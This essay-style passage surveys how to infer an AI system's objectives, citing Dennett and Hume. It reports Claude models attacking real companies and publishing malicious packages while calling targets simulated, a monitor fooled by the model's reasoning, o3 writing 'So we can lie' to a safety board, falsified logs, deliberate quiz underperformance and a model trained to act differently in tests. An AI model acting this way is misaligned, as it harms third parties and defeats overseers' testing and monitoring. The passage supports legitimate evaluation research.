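Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67% of continuations, down from 69%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. So the model's conduct depended on a false belief about permission. But it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns,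 and when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it always admitted that it had no permission. Anthropic called it reckless to attack a system the model believed was real.

An internal research model tested at length whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, and never when Anthropic wrote that the internet was simulated. It also always abandoned the task when given an explicit way to do so after its original target had gone offline. A false belief explains the model's conduct fairly well, although its aim of finishing the task may have helped to produce that belief.

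The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in the fourth incident had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test prevented it. Anthropic has investigated that case less thoroughly.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious software package that real organisations installed, while repeatedly writing that everything was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems about 1% of the time.

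That gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the copies hadn't seen the statement that the internet was simulated. A model with good reason to trust that statement should interpret the same evidence differently. If it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation, evidence that is 100 times as probable on the real internet still leaves odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards believing they are in one because so many of their training environments are simulations. To call the reasoning biased, we have to decide how confident the model should have been, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

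The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked in the ordinary way, and 27% of the time when told that its answer was private. This difference is harder to explain by the model's beliefs about whether the targets are real, because whether anyone reads an answer has no bearing on that.

Anthropic also added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. This suggests that the model cared little whether the target was real, but a careful model that still thought the risk tiny could also have carried on. Writing that a target might be real is compatible with a low $q$. When Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it answered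 that they would or might only 17% of the time in the edited runs, compared with 10% without the added signs.

When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So the model gave some weight to whether its targets were real, but it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop.

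Neither a false belief nor a reckless aim explains another result very well. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The reminder's content was the same in both positions, and there is no obvious reason for the model's aims to have changed within three turns. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity overrides the instruction. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, that would be a fault in the planner.

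Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity and found weak signs, which it treats as inconclusive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The question has practical consequences. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of what Mythos 5 did when it read only the model's actions, but only about 1% when it also read the model's reasoning, because the model's account of its own beliefs led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless.

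A configuration error can't explain everything Mythos 5 has done. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access in its own tests, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic has since simulated the conditions of the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. This time it was right, so the simulation can't show what the model would do if it believed its targets were real.

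## Does the behaviour come from one objective, several or none?

Most methods for inferring a model's objective assume that it has exactly one. Hume's Philo wouldn't have accepted that assumption, because when we see a body raised in a scale, we can't tell whether the hidden counterweight is one body or several. A trained network might also have several objectives, or it might have none and only a collection of habits that looks like purpose.

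### One reward or two

Suppose an agent can take one of three paths and collects whatever lies along it.

| Path | Coins | Gems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 5 | 5 |

One network might have two objectives, coins and gems, each worth a point per item, and add up the points. Another might have a single objective, treasure, worth a point per item of either kind. Both take the middle path, and they will make the same choices wherever we put the coins and gems.

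The same is true of any two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. Whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows, its expected totals add up:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_1\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_2\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t (R_1+R_2)\Big].$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the policy that maximises one also maximises the other. An observer couldn't tell the two agents apart even with Amin and Singh's mazes. We can also divide a single reward $R$ into two objectives, $S$ and $R-S$, for any function $S$.

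The difference matters when something changes one part and not the other. Suppose the developers retrain the agent in a room that contains only coins and give it no reward for collecting them. If the agent values coins and gems separately, the retraining may weaken only its interest in coins. At the three paths, it would then go right for the five gems. If it values treasure in general, the retraining would make gems less attractive too, but the agent would still take the middle path as long as treasure kept some value.

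Habits can be just as hard to count. Suppose a network has one habit of turning left and another of turning right, and at each junction the first determines the turn with probability 0.7. A single randomised policy that turns left 70% of the time produces the same record. An agent with a single objective that assigns slightly more value to left than right also produces this record, if its choices are partly random in the way Cao and colleagues assume.

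If an agent that turns left 70% of the time follows one habit for a whole run, it will turn left at both of the first two junctions in 70% of runs, compared with 49% if it chose independently at each junction. A single policy that remembers its first turn and repeats it would also produce the 70% figure, so that result wouldn't establish that the agent has two habits. Disabling the left-turning habit would distinguish the two explanations. An agent with two habits would then always turn right, while an agent with a single randomised policy would have no separate left-turning habit to disable.

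In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that a network that looked for cheese in mazes pursued different goals in different contexts. Eleven of its channels (sets of internal values) tracked the location of the cheese. The researchers could influence which goal the network pursued by changing a single internal value.

### Dennett's intentional stance

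Before we can count a model's objectives, we need to know what it takes to have one. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that it depends on how we can predict a thing's behaviour. We can predict what a thing will do from physics, or by assuming that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take what he calls the intentional stance, where we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, really having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way.

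Dennett argues that a lectern fails this test, even though we can correctly predict that it will stay put by saying that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is there now. We already knew what the lectern would do and made up a desire to match. The reward function that fits any policy has the same fault. "It is trying to move right" does better for the CoinRun agent, because it predicts that the agent will dodge enemies in its way and pass through an end wall if it can.

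Dennett denies that this makes goals a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can use physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders shares. If they never saw that he wanted to buy shares, they would miss a real pattern, because countless other movements would have placed the same order. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is "perfectly objective".

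Two interpretations of the same behaviour can work equally well. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour well over the years, but they fail on different occasions, and each man dismisses his own failures as noise. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones, who predicted she wouldn't, can dismiss his error just as Brown dismissed a wrong prediction about her dinner order. Dennett thinks there may be "no deeper fact of the matter" about which account gives her real beliefs.

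Dennett also mentions two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says the question of who is right has no answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's rival pairs of planner and reward function likewise predict the same behaviour but differ on which actions are errors. Dennett would reject some of those pairs, since the intentional stance starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes that assumption only where it has to. Starting from rationality is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

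Dennett expects rival interpretations to be rare for complicated systems. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the amount of water in a tank, so little about it ties its goal to temperature. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, work out that it was in Winnipeg in December and shop around for fuel, very few other interpretations would fit. A language model that does many kinds of work may therefore allow fewer rival interpretations than the CoinRun agent does.

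Ella's case is still worrying for anyone who has to rely on a model, because the two accounts disagree about the act that matters most. Dennett accepts that a close enough examination might have predicted her death, but only by abandoning the intentional stance for a more detailed one. Even if neither account describes a model's real goals, there is still a fact about what the model will do, and developers are free to look for it in the same way.

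### Can we measure goals from behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical score. The method takes a candidate goal and models agents that pursue it with every possible level of skill, assuming as little else about them as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. For example, a mouse might choose once per trial between two directions, one of which leads to cheese. The score is 1 bit if the mouse always goes towards the cheese, about 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it does so half the time.

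Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They have several objections:

- **Goals out of reach.** If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, any behaviour is perfect for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole.
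- **Vague goals.** The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to keep it for later. We can always add another condition to the goal.
- **Other agents.** If two mice compete, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

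The examples in the first group do little to weaken the case for inferring goals from behaviour, and Rajcic and Søgaard say such problems could easily be addressed. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, which is a reasonable score when the behaviour provides no evidence about that goal. The objection about vague goals is more serious, but an experimenter can settle many of the questions it raises by swapping the cheese for another kind or making it inedible until tomorrow. The mouse will either go for the new cheese or not, so there is a fact to discover. The objection about other agents shows that some goals are hard to compute, not that they don't exist.

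Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without trying to identify the agents' goals. Dennett also defines goals by how well an interpretation fits, but he considers a good fit a fact about the system.

### Goals as structures inside the network

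Realists think a goal is a state inside the agent that causes its behaviour. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett attributes an especially strong form of realism to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are things in the head, as real as blood vessels or viruses. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism, the view that believing something requires an internal representation of it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) suggests a compromise, on which if it is useful to treat a system as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one.

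The two sides also disagree about what evidence counts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares two philosophers' accounts of how to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person. Developers are in Lewis's position, since they can inspect every number in the network. Chalmers hopes they will eventually be able to keep a running log of an AI system's beliefs and goals.

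Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network's parameters, or weights, would reveal its goals, because different networks could pursue the same goal in completely different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the groups were in different places. They then trained other classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither the linear nor the non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the classifiers may be at fault, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't directly encode goals.

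A very small network shows how a classifier could fail to identify a network's task from its weights, even if the weights contain that information. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. In task A it should output "yes" for positive inputs, and in task B for negative ones. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve task A, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both solve task B. We can't infer the task from either weight alone, and no straight line separates the solutions to A from the solutions to B, so a linear classifier fails. But the product $uv$ is 1 for task A and −1 for task B.

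A non-linear classifier could learn this rule for two weights. But in larger networks, swapping hidden units also leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, which greatly increases the number of equivalent solutions. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) notes that standard classifiers don't explicitly account for these swaps.

Researchers have inferred facts about other networks' training from their weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained thousands of small image networks and could tell fairly accurately from a network's weights which of five image sets it had been trained on. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues trained language models to mention a secret topic whenever a code appeared in the prompt. They also trained an add-on that made such a model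 describe how its weights had changed. For 100 new models, descriptions of the topic scored 4.76 out of 5 on average with the add-on, and 1.21 when the researchers simply asked the model what it had learned.

But these methods don't transfer easily. The add-on was essentially useless for identifying news stories that other models had learned. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 sets of changes to one language model. A classifier perfectly separated changes that trained the model to prefer harmful answers from changes that trained it to prefer unhelpful ones, but that test included only five sets. Paul also altered the model by a different method, without training. A classifier that could recognise harmful training rated all the new changes as healthier than every harmful one it had learned to recognise.

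The failure with linear networks is weak evidence about large models. A network that only sorts points takes no actions and makes no plans, and its "goal" is just the task it learned. Most of the successes are limited in a similar way, because the methods identify what a network was trained on. A classifier that did this perfectly would answer "coins" for the CoinRun agent, which was trained to collect coins but learned to run to the end of the level.

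### Judging an agent by its own map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of evidence. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, grids with walls and a goal square, written out as text. The model saw the whole grid and had to reach the goal one step at a time. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. It did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, as we would expect if it was trying to reach the goal and had limited skill.

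The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. On another grid, with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association competed with its instructions. A weak second objective of collecting keys could produce the same results.

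They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and, on average, placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. The researchers treated the reconstructed grid as the model's beliefs and checked whether its moves made sense there. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal with a false idea of where things were.

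That figure needs some caution, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some of the model's mistakes would look correct by chance even on a wrong map. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they limited the probe to a single position each for the model and the goal. The moves fitted better when they allowed several positions, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

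To test whether the model used this information, they replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. A probe can therefore read information that the model may not be using at that point. Finding the goal square on the map also doesn't show that the model wants to reach it. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a model trying to avoid the goal square would need to know where it was.

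### A hidden fact or no fact

Hume's argument assumes that there is a definite number of gods, which could be one, thirty thousand or none. We can't infer that number from the world, but we could count the gods if we could meet them.

Even a complete understanding of how a model works might not settle how many objectives it has. Suppose the agent on the three paths used some of the same machinery to value coins and gems, so that retraining it to value coins less also reduced its interest in gems by half as much. We could know exactly how this worked and still describe it as either two connected objectives or one objective with two parts. Even a realist about objectives might have no reason to prefer one description. For Dennett, if both predicted the agent's behaviour equally well, there would be nothing more to find out about which was correct.

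The number of objectives we say an agent has doesn't change the facts that matter to a developer, such as whether it would still go after gems if it lost its interest in coins. If two accounts of its objectives disagree about that, we can run an experiment to decide between them. If they agree about what the agent would do in every situation, and after every kind of retraining or internal change, then picking the wrong number will never lead to a wrong prediction.

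## What if the model behaves differently when it is tested?

The planets keep to the same orbits whether or not an astronomer is watching, so Hume's Philo and Cleanthes never had to ask whether someone had arranged the order of the world for their inspection. We can't assume that a trained model behaves the same way when it is observed. If it can tell a test from ordinary use, its evaluators may learn only how it behaves in tests, just as we learn only how a driver behaves near speed cameras if they slow down for them.

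### Acting on signs of a test

The term "evaluation awareness" covers several abilities. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. Recognising a test makes the result misleading only if the model acts on it. A model may recognise that a maths question comes from a benchmark and still answer it as it normally would.

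*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines evaluation awareness by the model's behaviour. Let $h$ be the record of the interaction so far, and let $z$ be any other information the model has when it acts, such as a standing instruction from the developers. The policy $\pi(a\mid h,z)$ gives the probability of action $a$ given both. The model is evaluation-aware if this probability varies with $z$ and $z$ is correlated with whether the model is being tested.

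The correlation can be weak, and the model doesn't need a concept of a test. The definition covers a model with a hidden aim that behaves well whenever it sees signs of an evaluator. It also covers a model that learned to behave well only on tidily formatted test questions and stops when the formatting changes. The two models can behave the same way throughout the test.

### What a finite test can't separate

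Santos-Grueiro's argument has four steps:

1. Let $\theta$ be a hypothesis about the model's alignment, for instance that it has a certain objective or follows certain rules. Each hypothesis implies a policy $\pi_\theta$, covering every possible interaction.
2. A test $E$ can produce only a finite set of interactions, $H_E$.
3. Each hypothesis gives every interaction in $H_E$ a probability. Let $q_i$ be the probability of the evaluator's $i$th input, given what came before, and let $p_i(z)$ be the probability of the model's $i$th response under $\pi_\theta$ when the signal is $z$. We multiply all of these together, then average over the signals the model might receive during a test:

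$$P_\theta(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid E)\prod_i q_i\,p_i(z).$$

4. If two hypotheses imply the same responses throughout the test, every factor in this formula is the same for both. They give every possible set of results the same probability, so no way of scoring the results can separate them.

Santos-Grueiro calls the hypotheses that match the true one in this way its indistinguishability set. The set is an equivalence class, and a perfect score shows only that the model belongs to it.

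The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only behaviour on a finite set of interactions, that the possible policies can depend on $z$, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything in the test but disagree elsewhere.

The argument depends almost entirely on that last assumption. If two policies agree throughout a test, the test can't distinguish them, whatever the reason for their agreement. The CoinRun agent met this condition without being aware of any test, because getting the coin and going right led to the same behaviour on every training level. Santos-Grueiro accepts that finite testing is enough to leave some hypotheses indistinguishable.

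Evaluation awareness is another reason why more testing of the same kind may not help. Without it, evaluators could draw their tests at random from the situations the model will meet in use. A model that misbehaved in 3% of those situations would pass 100 such tests with probability $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, so we could learn a good deal from even a modest number of tests. But this calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that responds to signs of a test could misbehave in every real case and in none of the tests, even if the tasks were otherwise identical.

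Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents crossing a grid that contains lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment, meaning ordinary use after release, guardrails are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. Only layouts without guardrails would have exposed the second agent in testing, and a handful of them would have done so almost at once.

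The size of the possible gap depends on how much the model can learn about its situation. Let $R$ say whether the model is in a test or in deployment, with both equally likely beforehand, and let $Z$ now stand for everything it observes. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the observations reveal about $R$. If they let the model guess correctly 60% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.02 and the limit is about 0.2. A model that never misbehaved in tests could then misbehave in at most a fifth of real cases. If the observations reveal nothing, the limit is zero. This offers little comfort about rare disasters, though. To guarantee a gap below one in 10,000, the mutual information would have to be under 0.000000005, which nobody could verify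 in practice.

### A model trained to switch

To show that a real language model can have such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to give one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. When the instructions were worded as they had been in training, the model gave the right label every time, even for prompts it hadn't seen.

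Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions but kept their meaning. The model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. It gave neither label in two-thirds of cases, and in the other 960 it chose the evaluation label 959 times, whichever situation the instructions described. It had learned to react to particular phrases rather than to the idea of a test.

The experiment shows that a network can hold a policy of this kind. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to argue against the hope that training excludes such policies because it favours simple solutions. It is weak evidence against that hope, because the training examples explicitly taught the switch. We would need to know how often models acquire such a switch without being taught it. The theorem doesn't help either, because it shows only that a deceptive policy could produce a clean record, not that one probably did. Santos-Grueiro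 denies that good behaviour implies deception.

### Passing a hundred tests

How much a perfect record should reassure us depends on what share of tests a bad policy would recognise. Suppose a hidden bad policy recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in them, but fails every test it doesn't recognise. It passes 100 independent tests with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If we initially gave such a policy a 10% probability, and a good model would always pass, a perfect record should lower that to about 0.07%.

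If the bad policy recognises every test, it is certain to pass, just as the good model is. Passing is then no evidence against it, and we should still give it a 10% probability after a million passes.

The encouraging result for 95% is also fragile. If all 100 tests follow one template, and the policy has a 95% chance of recognising it, the policy has a 95% chance of passing the whole set. A policy that recognises 95% of independent tests, but misbehaves in only 1% of the ones it misses, has about the same chance of passing. In both cases our 10% falls only to about 9.5%.

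### Reasoning about graders

Some of the most capable AI models of their time reason about who is checking them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied this in OpenAI's o3 while it was being trained with rewards meant only to make it more capable. They call it metagaming, after players of tabletop games who use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model is metagaming when it reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of its scenario, even if it never considers whether it is being tested or is wrong about what the grader rewards.

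In one scenario, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy to a safety board. It wrote that the board couldn't check the copy, added "So we can lie", and then raised the risk that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions.

Over this stage of training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in at least one scenario the length hardly changed. Incentives seem to matter more. The model came to write about being evaluated much more often when a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

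More metagaming didn't reliably mean better or worse conduct. In the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during this training but ended near where it began. In many of the alignment tests, it either rose or stayed high. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared a late stage of this training with the released o3, which had since had alignment training:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
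|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a quiz | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The apparent success in the first row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its metagaming. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart when it published the study.

### Can models recognise tests, and does it matter?

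*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest one tested did best. Typical safety tests can be much easier to spot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

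These models were answering a direct question about a transcript, so the results don't show that they would raise the question themselves or act on the answer. The evidence on whether they would is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, saying so has little effect on what they do.

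*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what a model hiding its faults would do. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. Poor test results can therefore mislead us as easily as good ones, because a model may misbehave in a test when it has misread what the testers want.

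Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The line also gave a clue to what the benchmark was measuring, so the result may be more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's than it first appears.

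Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge connected internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or even whether it makes the model look better or worse. Without that information, we don't know which way to correct the test results.

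### Tests the model can't recognise

If nothing distinguished a test from real use, a model couldn't behave differently in the two, and ordinary sampling would work again. Williams and colleagues came close to this by having a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

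The method also made useful forecasts. In 13 comparisons where the rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in 7. But the method underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2.

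Similar recognition rates show that neither kind of conversation looks much like a traditional test, but a model could still find some other difference between the two. Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of catching it. And a model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone might read the conversation could pass even a perfect simulation, then misbehave when it thinks nobody will.

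Developers could instead train the model to ignore the signs. Santos-Grueiro tried this in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), penalising models for internal activity that revealed whether they were in a test. The training reduced the targeted failures without measurably harming the models' usefulness. But in some cases the internal activity still carried this information after the behaviour had improved, and in others the failures returned as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to switch policies but can't guarantee that it won't.

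### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem applies only to evaluators who see just inputs and outputs. Two policies that agree throughout a test may still produce their answers by different internal steps, and an investigator who could read those steps might be able to tell them apart. Investigators could also use further training to change what the model believes about its grader, so that the experiment doesn't depend on the model failing to notice a test.

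Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of the difference. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to annotate their code more often in tests than in deployment. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the gap between tests and deployment was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65.3 points in a second, smaller one.

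Researchers can check this more directly by suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising a test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, it should behave worse when it can't recognise it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing one such pattern in Claude Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention testing less. Random changes had much smaller effects, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes similar results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where one of the suppressed patterns represented fake or suspicious content.

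That detail allows another explanation. A model that can no longer tell when something is suspicious may go along with a harmful request because it missed the warning signs, not because it stopped behaving well for an evaluator. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know what else the pattern does when the model works with real users.

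## Which objectives does knowledge of the training process rule out?

Philo asked Cleanthes whether he had ever watched worlds form. Developers do watch models form, and they can keep a full record of the process. Experiments with CoinRun showed that such a record doesn't necessarily reveal the model's objective, but it does show which behaviour earned reward. Many conceivable objectives would have led to different behaviour. For example, an agent that wanted to stay at the start of each level would have earned no reward.

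### Recovering the reward from the change in behaviour

Developers usually begin reinforcement learning with a language model that has already learned to write by imitating text. They often penalise it for drifting away from this starting model, so that it doesn't end up writing nonsense that the grader happens to like. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the same probability for the model in training. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

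$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first part is the average reward. The second is the penalty, which is zero if the model hasn't changed, and $\beta$ sets its strength. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. If we use this definition to replace $R$ in the first expression, it becomes

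$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

The model can't affect $\beta\log Z(x)$. The remaining sum measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If training has reached it, we can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

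The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model chooses equally between answers A and B. After training, it chooses A 90% of the time. The reward for A must then exceed the reward for B by

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}-\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=\ln 9\approx 2.2.$$

Someone who saw only the trained model would know that it favours A, but not whether training caused this. If the starting model had already chosen A 90% of the time, the same final behaviour would mean that training rewarded both answers equally.

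Cao and colleagues needed a second environment to recover a reward, because an agent's choice may depend on what it expects to gain later. Here the interaction ends with the model's answer, so one environment is enough to recover the reward up to a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the behaviour of a model that can't choose its prompts.

In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum. If the developers in the example had stopped when the model chose A 70% of the time, the formula would have given a reward difference of 0.85 instead of 2.2. The model may also never produce a very good answer during training. If the starting model gives an answer with a probability of one in a billion, the developers will probably never see it, and the model can't learn from the reward that answer would have earned.

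### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Developers have the reward function, but it is often a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and nobody can say exactly what it rewards. Outsiders usually don't have it. Researchers have therefore tried to reconstruct it from how a model's answers change.

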